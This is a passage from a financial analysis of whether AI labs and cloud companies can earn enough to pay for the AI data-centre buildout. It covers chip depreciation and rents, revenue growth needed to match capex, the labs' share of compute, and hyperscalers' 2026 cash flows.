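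Anthropic needs $1.469 trillion in revenue by the same method, which brings the total for the two labs to $2.79 trillion. With a 10 percent return and a 40 percent cash margin, the total falls to $733 billion. The lower return has the larger effect, reducing the total to $1.21 trillion on its own, compared with $1.68 trillion for the higher margin alone.

The labs' current sales hardly affect these results. Doubling them lowers the requirement in the main case by only 2 or 3 percent, because about three-quarters of each valuation comes from cash earned after year ten. The assumed valuations matter much more. At the higher figures investors were discussing in the autumn, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the range becomes $1.41 trillion to $5.37 trillion.

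Peterson's figures measure what the labs must earn to satisfy their shareholders. If investors halved both valuations, the data centres would cost the same, so the capital charge would not change. The labs could also pay all their computing bills and still give shareholders a disappointing return.

| Estimate | What the revenue must pay for | Who receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital charge at 10% | $2 trillion of assets, before running costs | Owners of the assets | $410 billion a year |
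| Cahn | About $750 billion of 2026 capex | AI companies, from users | $1.5 trillion over the assets' life |
| Hammond's team, break-even | Five companies' AI spending | Cloud companies | $300 billion a year |
| Hammond's team, strong returns | Five companies' AI spending | AI application sellers, from users | $1 trillion a year |
| Sheridan's team | $1.73 trillion of capex, 2026–27 | Cloud companies | $475 billion a year, 2028–30 |
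| Peterson | Two labs' share valuations | OpenAI and Anthropic | $733 billion to $2.79 trillion in year ten |

The amounts in the table range from $300 billion to $2.79 trillion, but much of the gap arises because the estimates cover different amounts of spending and different periods. Sheridan's team estimates that each $1 trillion of capex must bring in about $180 billion of revenue a year to break even and $275 billion to earn the team's target return. The 10 percent capital charge plus running costs comes to $226 billion a year. Cahn's rule gives $400 billion a year if the assets last five years.

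Cahn's figure is the highest of these because it includes the labs' costs and profit as well as the cloud companies'. The same difference can explain much of the gap between Goldman's numbers. If labs paid the $475 billion that Sheridan's team considers necessary, and their revenue was 1.7 times their computing cost, users would have to spend about $800 billion a year, which is not far from Hammond's $1 trillion.

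### How long AI chips keep their value

All these estimates except Peterson's depend on how long the equipment keeps generating revenue. If chips last three years instead of five, the depreciation in Sheridan's calculation rises by $161 billion a year, and the revenue needed rises by about a third, to $636 billion.

Cloud companies now write off servers over five or six years, up from three or four, according to Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. But in early 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. It also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Microsoft and Alphabet use six, according to 李佳 (2026), in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*.

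Assuming a longer useful life for a chip raises reported profit but brings in no cash. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that people confuse the choice of depreciation period with whether the chip earns more than it cost to finance. A company can depreciate a chip over a sensible period and still have made a bad investment.

The investor Michael Burry accuses the large technology companies of understating depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Companies often defend their long depreciation schedules by pointing out that their older chips are fully booked. Burry replies that this "confuses physical utilization with value creation", and compares old chips to the old planes that airlines keep for busy holidays but that make little money. The blog post *Mind The GAAP Again* (dshr, 2026) adds that customers rent old chips partly because they cannot get new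 ones. That demand could vanish when the shortage ends. Nvidia now releases a new chip every year, which makes older ones less attractive sooner.

dshr is also sceptical about the buildings. Morgan Stanley assumes that they last 15 years, but data centres under construction may not suit even Nvidia's next major generation of equipment. Owners might then have to pay for expensive refits, which none of the calculations above include.

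Cooper does not find the accounting lives unreasonable. Companies use equipment differently, so they can have good reasons to choose different lives. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from their cost before calculating depreciation, which narrows the difference in annual depreciation between a short life and a long one. If a company chooses too long a life, it will eventually have to report higher depreciation or a loss. That gives managers some reason to be realistic, though a manager who wants higher profits this year may not worry much about a loss in four years.

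There is little evidence that the chips themselves wear out in three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster that replaced 0.36 percent of its Nvidia A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of its newer H100s. Google Cloud kept Nvidia's P100 chip in service until nine years after its launch.

Rents have been much less durable than the chips themselves. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and six years later the chip rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18 percent a year. Running it costs only about $0.40 an hour, so its owner still has good reason to rent it out. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

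The H100's rent has moved in both directions. It was more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026 as capacity sold out. Zeoli uses these prices to estimate what an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 earns after running costs, if customers rent it 70 percent of the time:

| Year of use | Net cash earned |
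|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 |
| 2 | $17,800 |
| 3 | $14,700 |
| 4 to 6, at $2.35 an hour | About $12,000 a year |

This buyer recovered the $40,000 and a 10 percent return within two years, so it hardly matters whether the chip lasts three years or six. Later buyers may need longer. A $40,000 chip that earned $12,000 a year from the start would take about four and a quarter years to recover its price and a 10 percent return. At the rent of October 2025, it would earn about $8,000 a year and take more than seven years. How much a chip's useful life matters therefore depends largely on future rents.

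Falling rents also make the level capital charge misleading, because the equipment has to earn more while it is new. If income from the $1.2 trillion of equipment fell by 18 percent a year, it would have to start at about $436 billion and end at $197 billion in the fifth year, instead of staying at $317 billion. Such a fall is plausible. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, a Microsoft paper, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) expect the price of AI output at any given level of quality to keep falling. They write that companies must cut costs at least as fast to earn the same return, and that much of the cost is hardware they have already bought. Better software can help; they roughly halved the chips needed for one set of requests by separating long requests from short ones.

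Zeoli argues that spreading a chip's cost evenly makes companies' profits look higher, however many years they spread it over. Under straight-line depreciation, an H100's owner records an expense of $6,667 a year for six years, which is 21 percent of the cash the chip generates in the first year and 56 percent in the last. A fast-growing company has mostly new chips, so its depreciation looks small relative to its cash. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31 percent of a fleet's net cash when the fleet grows by half each year and 40 percent when it stops growing, so margin would fall by about nine points even if accounting policy stayed the same and no chips broke.

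Depreciation is rising in any case. 李佳 writes that annual depreciation at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta was about $116 billion in June 2026, while their capex for the year was heading for about $750 billion. Companies start depreciating a data centre only when it opens, so much of the cost has yet to reduce their profits. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Oracle's depreciation will rise from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion in 2029, or 28 percent of expected revenue, even assuming that chips last up to six years.

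Five years seems a reasonable central assumption for the useful life of equipment. The A100 has earned its owners money for longer than that, and the H100 rented for four times its running cost even at its lowest price. But chips have been scarce for much of that time, and nobody has seen what a five-year-old chip earns after a buildout of this size. Testing a three-year life as well is a sensible precaution, even though few chips will physically fail that soon.

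### Returns that never appear as AI sales

Some of the revenue that pays for AI computers comes from selling products other than AI. Meta uses its chips to choose which advertisements to show, and Rajgopal notes that it does not rent computing power to outsiders, so its return comes mainly from higher advertising sales. An estimate that counts only subscriptions and payments for AI models would miss nearly all of that return.

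Sheridan's team expects Meta to spend $309 billion on AI in 2026 and 2027. To earn a 10 percent return on that, with the same mix of assets as in the $2 trillion example, Meta would need about $63 billion a year, plus around $6 billion to run the data centres. Its revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so AI would have to raise that by roughly 35 percent or cut costs by the same dollar amount. Any extra staff or sales expenses would raise the amount needed.

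Bank of America's *Exploring real revenue in AI* estimates that AI could add roughly $400 billion to digital advertising revenue through better targeting and measurement, about $500 billion to cloud revenue, and more than $200 billion in AI subscriptions. Leaving out advertising would seriously understate what the buildout could earn. However, these are estimates of potential revenue, and adding the cloud and subscription figures risks counting the same money twice, since labs can spend subscription revenue on renting cloud computing.

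Advertising gains are also hard to measure. Meta's sales would probably have grown somewhat with older technology, so only the growth beyond that counts as a return on its AI investment. Some of that extra growth may come from advertisers who move their budgets from another platform. That is a return for Meta, but if the other platform has also built data centres, the industry as a whole is no closer to recovering its costs.

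Lower costs can pay for computers just as higher sales can. If a cloud company uses AI to write software and saves $1 billion a year in wages, it has $1 billion more to cover its capital charge, even though no customer has bought any AI. The saving counts only if the company spends less or gets more valuable work done.

Some spending protects revenue that a company already has. Wang and Chen observe that hyperscalers invest partly because they might otherwise lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs. If Google would lose $20 billion a year in advertising revenue without AI search, preventing that loss is worth $20 billion a year, even if total sales stay the same. Outsiders can't check such a figure. Wang and Chen also warn that defensive spending can still destroy value when the new capacity earns little.

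Other benefits go to companies that did not pay for the data centres. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, ran in its automated laboratory. The partners reported a 40 percent fall in the cost of producing one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product from the work, but Peterson notes that the terms do not show whether OpenAI gets a share. If OpenAI receives only its normal usage fee, most of the gain goes to Ginkgo and its customers.

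Labs are trying to collect more of these gains through licences, royalties and ownership of other businesses. Such income would have to become very large to matter. Peterson compares the $330 billion of free cash flow that OpenAI needs each year with the $10.9 billion that Accenture, one of the largest consulting companies, generated in its 2025 financial year. A new services business of Accenture's size would supply about 3 percent of what OpenAI needs.

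The benefits to customers may also arrive late. Businesses often have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive, as Wang and Chen point out, citing electricity. A factory that saves money with AI in 2033 cannot help a cloud company recover the cost of chips bought in 2027 and retired in 2032. Even timely savings reach the cloud company only if competition leaves the labs able to charge for them.

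## When revenue could catch up with spending

The labs earn far less than the buildout costs, but their revenue has been growing faster than the spending. If both growth rates held, revenue would eventually catch up, and a short formula gives the date.

### The crossing time

Let R be a year's revenue and C a year's capex, and suppose that each is multiplied every year by a growth factor, g_R for revenue and g_C for capex. After t years revenue is R × g_R^t and capex is C × g_C^t. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives:

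t = ln(C ÷ R) ÷ (ln g_R − ln g_C)

Take $150 billion of revenue against $2 trillion of capex. The two labs' latest combined run-rate is $131 billion, so $150 billion is a reasonable guess for early 2027. Let capex grow 1.5-fold a year, the low end of what Patel expects between 2027 and 2028. Capex starts at 13.3 times revenue, and the logarithm of 13.3 is 2.59. If revenue triples every year:

t = 2.59 ÷ (1.099 − 0.405) = 3.7 years

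If revenue triples each year while capex grows by half, the ratio of capex to revenue halves each year. It falls from 13.3 to 6.7, then 3.3, then 1.7, and drops below 1 during the fourth year.

| Yearly revenue growth | Capex stays flat | Capex grows 1.5-fold | Capex doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |
| 2-fold | 3.7 years | 9.0 years | Never |

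The slower crossings in the middle column are not realistic forecasts. If revenue grows tenfold a year, it meets capex at $3.5 trillion a year, and if it grows threefold, at $9.1 trillion. If it grows twofold, they meet at $77 trillion, about 70 percent of the $111 trillion world economy. The $111 trillion figure comes from *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025), which extended the labs' fundraising trends in the same way and found that by 2033 three companies would have raised more than all the wealth in the world. If revenue only doubles each year, capex will have to stop growing 1.5-fold a year long before the nine years are up.

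The point where revenue equals capex is a rough marker, because the labs keep only part of their revenue as cash. If they kept 15 cents of each dollar, which was Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue tripled every year, their annual cash would take 6.5 years to match capex. But payback doesn't require revenue to match capex, because computers earn money for several years. Users would have to spend about $770 billion a year to pay for one year's $2 trillion of assets. Revenue tripling annually from $150 billion would reach that level in a year and a half, though the owners would have bought another year's worth of assets by then.

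### How fast revenue is growing now

The two labs' combined annualized revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, a pace of 7.5-fold growth a year. At that pace, revenue would match capital spending in 1.6 years.

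Growth has been much slower since. The rise from $105 billion to $131 billion took roughly three months, a rate of about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would catch up with spending in 5.5 years.

Anthropic's figures show how unstable these calculations are. Its run-rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it more than 80-fold in a year. Parekh reports that Dario Amodei told a conference he hoped this would not continue because it was too hard to handle. The table takes the run-rates from July onwards and applies each growth rate to both labs' revenue.

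| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's run-rate | Growth if it lasted a year | Time to meet capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 1.7-fold | 21 years |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 4.9-fold | 2.2 years |
| July to October | $65 billion to $81 billion | 2.4-fold | 5.5 years |

A few months of one company's sales can therefore support almost any answer.

Anthropic's growth did slow over the summer, though. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) split the quarterly revenue into months and estimated that the average monthly increase fell from about $760 million in the second quarter to $580 million in the third. He concluded that Anthropic had barely grown between July and September. Run-rates that became available later imply 9 percent growth over those two months, so "flattened" slightly overstated the slowdown.

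Blodget offers several explanations: August is often a slow month, Anthropic may have lacked the computers to meet demand, or customers may be spending more cautiously and moving some work to cheaper Chinese models. October's jump fits a seasonal lull or a shortage of computers better than weak demand, which would be unlikely to recover so quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) predicted a fourth-quarter pickup in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, before Anthropic published the October figure. OpenAI has not had a similar recovery.

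Anthropic warns in its filing that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, Ehsan reports. The forecasting company FutureSearch has a median forecast of $128 billion for Anthropic's run-rate in May 2027, which implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year from October.

Cape Fear Advisors give a much wider range for Anthropic's revenue over the next year. They estimate about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the filing. The low estimate already looks too low, because Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October and would have to stop growing almost completely to end up there.

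Forecasts of Anthropic's revenue have also been far too low before. In 2025, the company projected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion in its best case, according to Heninger. It passed the best case more than a year early, with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026.

### What tenfold growth would require

Dwarkesh expected Anthropic's revenue to reach an annual pace of $100 billion to $150 billion by the end of 2026. Repeating its tenfold growth would bring that to at least $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a lab's computing capacity only triples each year, so each unit of computing would have to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue. He sees three ways for that to happen: higher margins, higher computing prices, or a larger share of computers serving customers.

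Suppose a lab uses 40 percent of its computers to serve customers and earns a margin of 80 percent on them, close to Dwarkesh's estimate for Anthropic's best model. Of each dollar that customers pay, 20 cents covers the computers that served them. If those computers bring in 3.3 times the revenue and rents stay the same, their cost falls to 6 cents per dollar, which is a margin of 94 percent. Changing the other two factors lowers the margin the lab needs:

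| What else changes | Margin needed on serving customers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% |
| Serving share rises from 40% to 60% | 91% |
| Rents double | 88% |
| Both | 82% |

Using more of its computers to serve customers could not raise the lab's revenue enough on its own, because the lab would need 133 percent of them. Labs also want to keep computers for research. Dwarkesh finds margins of around 95 percent hard to believe, because a lab can charge only for how much better its model is than the next best one. He therefore expects higher computing prices to account for much of the increase if revenue keeps growing this fast.

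Dwarkesh notes that spot prices for renting chips are already more than 40 percent above their February low, and that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, roughly twice the spot price. He thinks rents could go much higher. If an AI model running on a single H100 could do a software engineer's job, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its current price. Patel objects that a million new software engineers would make each one cheaper. Dwarkesh isn't sure, because economists generally find that skilled immigration does not reduce wages in the long run.

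The share of revenue that reaches the companies that own the data centres depends on which of these changes supplies the growth. If the growth comes entirely from higher margins, the lab in the example spends 15 cents of each dollar on computers, including those it uses for research. If rents double, it spends 30 cents, and the data centre owners would receive twice as much from the same trillion dollars of revenue.

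Anthropic's newer products make it harder for revenue to catch up with spending. Its agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need more computing than its other products, according to EconoTimes. Revenue per computer rises only if the price customers pay for each task increases by a larger percentage than the computing it needs.

### Chips and the labs' share of them

Even the threefold growth in computing may not last. Dwarkesh attributes it to yearly gains of 1.4-fold from better chips, 1.2-fold from new factories, and 1.8-fold from AI taking factory capacity away from phones and other devices. The last source is running out. He expects AI's share of one of TSMC's most advanced production lines to rise from 60 percent to 86 percent by the end of 2027, and taking the rest of the line would then increase AI's capacity there by only 16 percent. Better chips and new factories alone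 would increase computing about 1.7-fold a year.

More money will not quickly produce more chip factories. The most advanced ones need lithography machines that only ASML makes, with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Patel expects about 100 of these machines a year by 2030, and says that earlier in 2026 Zeiss did not expect to need to make enough mirrors for even that many. He thinks a buyer who got a machine from ASML for $400 million could resell it for more than $1 billion. Prices like that give suppliers a reason to expand, but companies further down the supply chain take years to recognize the demand.

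The labs can still grow faster than the world's supply of computing by taking a larger share of it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. By its estimate, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic at least 1 million, out of about 16 million worldwide. The world total assumes that chips begin operating three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the labs' share is higher.

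Patel says the two labs are taking about 30 percent of the capacity added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 percent in 2027. These are shares of new computers only, so they should be higher than Epoch AI's figure for the labs' share of all computers. Patel also counts the machines Amazon uses to sell Anthropic's models, but Epoch AI does not.

The labs would have to take 70 to 80 percent of the new capacity added in 2028 to reach a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of that year. Patel doubts they can. They would need to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt per year to outbid everyone else, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell that much capacity.

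Taking a larger share of the world's computing can add to the labs' growth only temporarily. Epoch AI calculates that if the labs start with 20 percent and expand a third faster than the world total, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. For the labs to keep quadrupling their computing every year, the world would have to more than double its AI capex every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

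The two growth rates in the crossing formula are therefore connected. Once the labs' share stops rising, revenue can grow faster only if each computer brings in more or capex grows faster, and faster capex growth delays the crossing. If revenue triples every year, raising capex growth from 1.5-fold to twofold a year moves the crossing from 3.7 years away to 6.4.

Revenue could catch up sooner if spending slowed. Epoch AI points out that the stock of computers can keep growing for years on a flat budget, as long as companies install new machines faster than old ones retire. Revenue could then keep rising while capex stayed flat. But investors might cut their budgets because sales had disappointed them, in which case revenue and spending would both grow more slowly.

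### What customers will pay

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the labs can charge. Patel says a newcomer can easily compete by renting a rack of Nvidia chips, downloading Moonshot's Kimi model and some free software, and selling access through an online marketplace. He says this already earns more than the computers cost to rent. Nolan suggests that cheaper rivals may explain Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter.

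When a customer switches from Claude to Kimi, the lab loses the whole sale, but some cloud company still rents out the computers that run Kimi. This kind of competition therefore hurts the labs' revenue more than the data centres' income. It could even increase the number of computers in use, if lower prices bring in enough new work.

The labs also lose sales when they hold back their best models. Patel complained in August that cheaper competitors could catch up with the models on sale because OpenAI had not released Astra and Anthropic was withholding a successor to its Mythos model. OpenAI has since made Astra public, which suggests that such delays can be short. But even a short delay could be expensive. Cape Fear Advisors found in Anthropic's filing that over 80 percent of the lab's third-quarter revenue came from models less than about six months old. A lab that waited six months to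 release a new model would be selling older ones that customers had largely stopped using.

How much customers gain from AI ultimately limits how much the labs can earn. Patel thinks users keep most of the value from AI. For example, he believes the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from the labs' models than the labs make from Jane Street. That leaves room for higher prices, but customers will stop buying well before their gains reach zero.

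Anthropic's prospectus describes its market as the work of office and other knowledge workers worldwide, who earned more than $40 trillion in 2025. If revenue grew tenfold a year, it would catch up with capital spending at $3.5 trillion, and AI users would be spending the equivalent of 9 percent of those wages. If revenue grew threefold a year, it would catch up at $9.1 trillion, or 23 percent. Spending 9 percent seems possible if AI does a good deal of office work, but 23 percent would require AI to replace or add an enormous amount of it within four years. Cape Fear Advisors note that the prospectus doesn't estimate how much of this market Anthropic could realistically win.

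Much of the recent growth came from existing customers. FutureSearch cites a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, so Anthropic's customers of a year ago now spend about nine times as much. A company whose annual bill rose from $1 million to $9 million may well have been able to afford the increase. The same growth next year would raise its bill to $81 million, and at the end of September only about 250 customers were spending even $10 million a year.

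### Paying for capacity before it earns

Owners pay for a data centre long before it earns any income. Patel says that the buildings for next year's computers have to go up this year, and that owners must order turbines for power plants even earlier. Servers arrive last and can be installed fairly quickly. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave took about three months to install its hardware in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

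At the unit costs used earlier, the owners of a one-gigawatt site opening in January 2029 would spend about $40 billion before any customer pays them. About $17.5 billion would go to the building and power supply during 2027 and 2028, and $22.4 billion to servers in the last months of 2028.

This delay explains part of the gap between revenue and capex. If computers earn their first revenue a year after their owners pay for them, it is fairer to compare revenue with the previous year's capex. With capex growing 1.5-fold a year and revenue growing threefold, this comparison shortens the time until revenue catches up by about seven months, from 3.7 years to 3.2.

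Labs usually sign contracts before construction starts, so they have to guess how much they will sell two years ahead. Combined revenue of $150 billion would grow to $1.35 trillion in two years if it tripled each year, but to only $600 billion if it doubled. Labs that order enough computers for the higher figure and get the lower one will have more than twice what they need. The owner of an unfinished site can postpone buying the servers, which are over half the cost, but has already paid for much of the building.

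Anthropic made one such bet in November 2025, when it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Its revenue run-rate was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply in 2026. The run-rate has grown ninefold since the announcement, so the lenders' confidence looks justified so far. Anthropic's later commitments are eighteen times as large as that plan, and another ninefold rise would take its run-rate above $700 billion.

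Anthropic has some time for its revenue to catch up with its spending. In *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, Phillips (2026) expects the company to have roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its listing, or 44 percent of the $451.6 billion it has committed to spend by the end of 2030.

### When spending more than one earns is sound

Dwarkesh argues that a growing company should spend more than it takes in, and Patel adds that it should borrow as much as it can. Both arguments hold only if new capacity returns more than the cost of the capital that funds it.

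Two hypothetical companies each buy computers for $100, use them for five years and pay investors 10 percent a year. Both double their spending every year, from $100 to $200, $400 and then $800. They differ only in how much their computers earn after running costs.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income per $100 of computers | $30 | $24 |
| Return per year | 15% | 6% |
| Value today of five years' income, at 10% | $114 | $91 |
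| Yearly profit after depreciation, before interest | $10 | $4 |
| Income in the fourth year | $210 | $168 |
| Free cash flow in the fourth year | −$590 | −$632 |

Company A creates $14 of value for every $100 it spends, while Company B destroys $9. Company A should keep spending as long as it can find customers. Both companies have income that doubles every year, report a profit before interest, and need large amounts of new money. While that money keeps coming, Company B can use it to pay earlier investors. When the growth stops, Company B's computers will have returned $120 for each $100 spent on them, but investors needed about $132.

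A high cost of capital can make an otherwise profitable investment lose money. Patel imagines Anthropic borrowing at 20 percent interest to buy extra capacity, because that would still be cheaper than renting from SpaceX. At 20 percent, each $100 of computers has to earn $33 a year, and even Company A loses money.

For an investor judging which company a lab resembles, the revenue from its newest computers is a better guide than the average, which includes older and more profitable ones. Anthropic's revenue rose by $3.00 for each extra dollar it spent on computing between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only $1.26 between the second and third. Other cash costs were about 27 percent of revenue, or 34 cents of that $1.26. That would leave 92 cents to cover each extra dollar of computing, so the latest growth may have cost slightly more than it brought in.

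One quarter is not enough to settle the matter, because Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term capacity that it plans to replace, and it was using some of the extra computers for research that will bring in revenue later. If long-term contracts lower its costs and the figure still stays near $1.26, the reinvestment argument will be much harder to defend.

Research makes the judgement harder. Dwarkesh asked Patel to imagine a lab with 20 gigawatts that moves 2 of them from serving customers to training. If each gigawatt could bring in $100 billion a year, the lab would give up $200 billion in annual revenue, and its shareholders would ask why. Patel answered that better models will earn more later.

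That is a sound reason if the advantage lasts long enough to pay for the research. If competitors catch up within months, the lab has to repeat the research just to keep its customers, which makes the spending a running cost. Since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models about six months old or newer, it seems safest to subtract the full cost of research each year. After that subtraction, Anthropic still had about $4.1 billion of adjusted income in the first nine months of 2026, while OpenAI spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned.

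## What cloud companies and chipmakers can pay from their own profits

Companies that made large profits before they sold any AI are paying for most of the buildout. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had combined operating income of $114.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of $27 billion. Much of that operating income came from businesses that would exist without the labs. Google Services, the part of Alphabet that includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion, and Amazon's retail business earned $10.3 billion. Meta gets 98 percent of its revenue from advertising.

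A data centre can therefore still be built when a lab's cash flow is weak, as long as the company that orders it can pay. But these profits depend partly on the labs. Amazon's cloud division earned $17.8 billion in the quarter, some of it from renting computers to the labs, and it would have less to spend if they stopped paying.

### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Dividends and buybacks |
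|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | No buybacks |
| Amazon | About 42 | 75.9 | About −34 | No dividend |
| Microsoft | 55–64 | 45.2 | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | – |
| **Total** | **172–181** | **207.4** | **About −27** | |

The four companies fell about $27 billion short on $207 billion of capex, so their own businesses paid for roughly 87 percent of it.

Amazon's quarterly cash flow in the table is an estimate based on its operating cash flow for the twelve months to September, which was $168.3 billion, or an average of $42 billion a quarter (Amazon, 2026). *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives its third-quarter capex as $75.9 billion. That is a little less than the $79 billion mentioned earlier, probably because it subtracts incentives and sales of old equipment. The estimated shortfall of $34 billion is consistent with the $34.8 billion fall in Amazon's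 twelve-month free cash flow between June and September.

The companies also count leases differently in their capex. Microsoft includes finance leases, even though it pays little cash for them at the start. If leases made up no more than a fifth of its capex, its operating cash flow was between $55 billion and $64 billion. Meta includes only the repayments on its finance leases, as they fall due. Alphabet's and Amazon's figures cover only purchases. A company that leases more can therefore look better or worse than its rivals, depending on which company's definition an analyst uses.

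### Alphabet's free cash flow stayed negative

Alphabet's free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter and fell further in the third. The table combines the capex and cash flow figures from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, with the second-quarter figure from Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
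|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

In the second quarter, capex rose by $9.3 billion from the first quarter, while operating cash flow fell by $6.8 billion. Either change alone would have left free cash flow slightly positive.

The third quarter is odder, because Alphabet's operating income was 30 percent higher than a year earlier but its operating cash flow was 13 percent lower. Most of the difference came from working capital, the money tied up in unpaid customer bills, unsold goods and similar items. It absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that outflow, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion.

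Some of this money should come back. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. The company does not explain the increase, but it now sells complete systems built around its TPU chips, and unsold systems count as inventory. If they account for the increase, Alphabet will recover the cash when customers pay for them.

Alphabet's capital spending is rising too fast for this to restore positive free cash flow for long. The company must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan. If operating cash flow stays at the third quarter's level, free cash flow that quarter will be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion. Gerut puts expected capital spending for 2027 at $300 billion. Operating cash flow was about $180 billion over the past year, so even if it grew 20 percent, it would fall roughly $85 billion short of that spending.

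Slower advertising growth has added only a little to the problem so far. Search revenue grew 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 17 percent in the second. Five more points of growth would have added about $2.8 billion of revenue, while capex rose by $6.4 billion in the same three months. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ad clicks grew 8 percent in the third quarter and 11 percent over the first nine months, so the slowdown is recent.

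Alphabet is also short of its own computers. In July it warned that it would have to rent capacity from other cloud companies at higher cost, according to S&P Global (2026). That rent will lower its operating cash flow.

### Microsoft still pays its own way

Microsoft is the only one of the four with clearly positive free cash flow. Its $18.6 billion was 27 percent less than a year earlier, 东方财富网 reports, but it covered the $10.2 billion the company paid to shareholders (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1* results). *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to remain positive for the financial year that ends in June 2027.

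Part of this strength comes from spending less than planned. Microsoft now expects capex of about $170 billion in calendar 2026, down from the $190 billion it forecast in May. Hood attributed some of the third quarter's lower figure to other companies delivering capacity late, and Microsoft will presumably pay for that capacity later. She expects capex to exceed $50 billion in the fourth quarter.

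Microsoft has also shifted its capex toward short-lived equipment such as processors, which made up about 75 percent of the total in the third quarter, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. Chips start bringing in revenue sooner than new buildings, which helps cash flow now. But Microsoft will have to replace the chips sooner, and it will eventually need more buildings to put them in.

Amazon has moved furthest in the other direction. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. It then fell to −$7.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, according to Amazon, and to −$42.4 billion in the twelve months to September. Over that last year, operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion, while purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, or about $2.50 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow.

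Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the company can afford the programme. He expects the cloud division to grow by 40 percent in each of the next two years, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That would take annual cloud revenue from $184 billion to $361 billion. If the profit margin stayed at the third quarter's 39 percent, yearly operating income from the cloud would rise by about $68 billion, more than the past year's deficit. However, 鲍 reports that Amazon expects capex to rise significantly in 2027 from about $220 billion this year, so the deficit could easily grow before the extra profit arrives.

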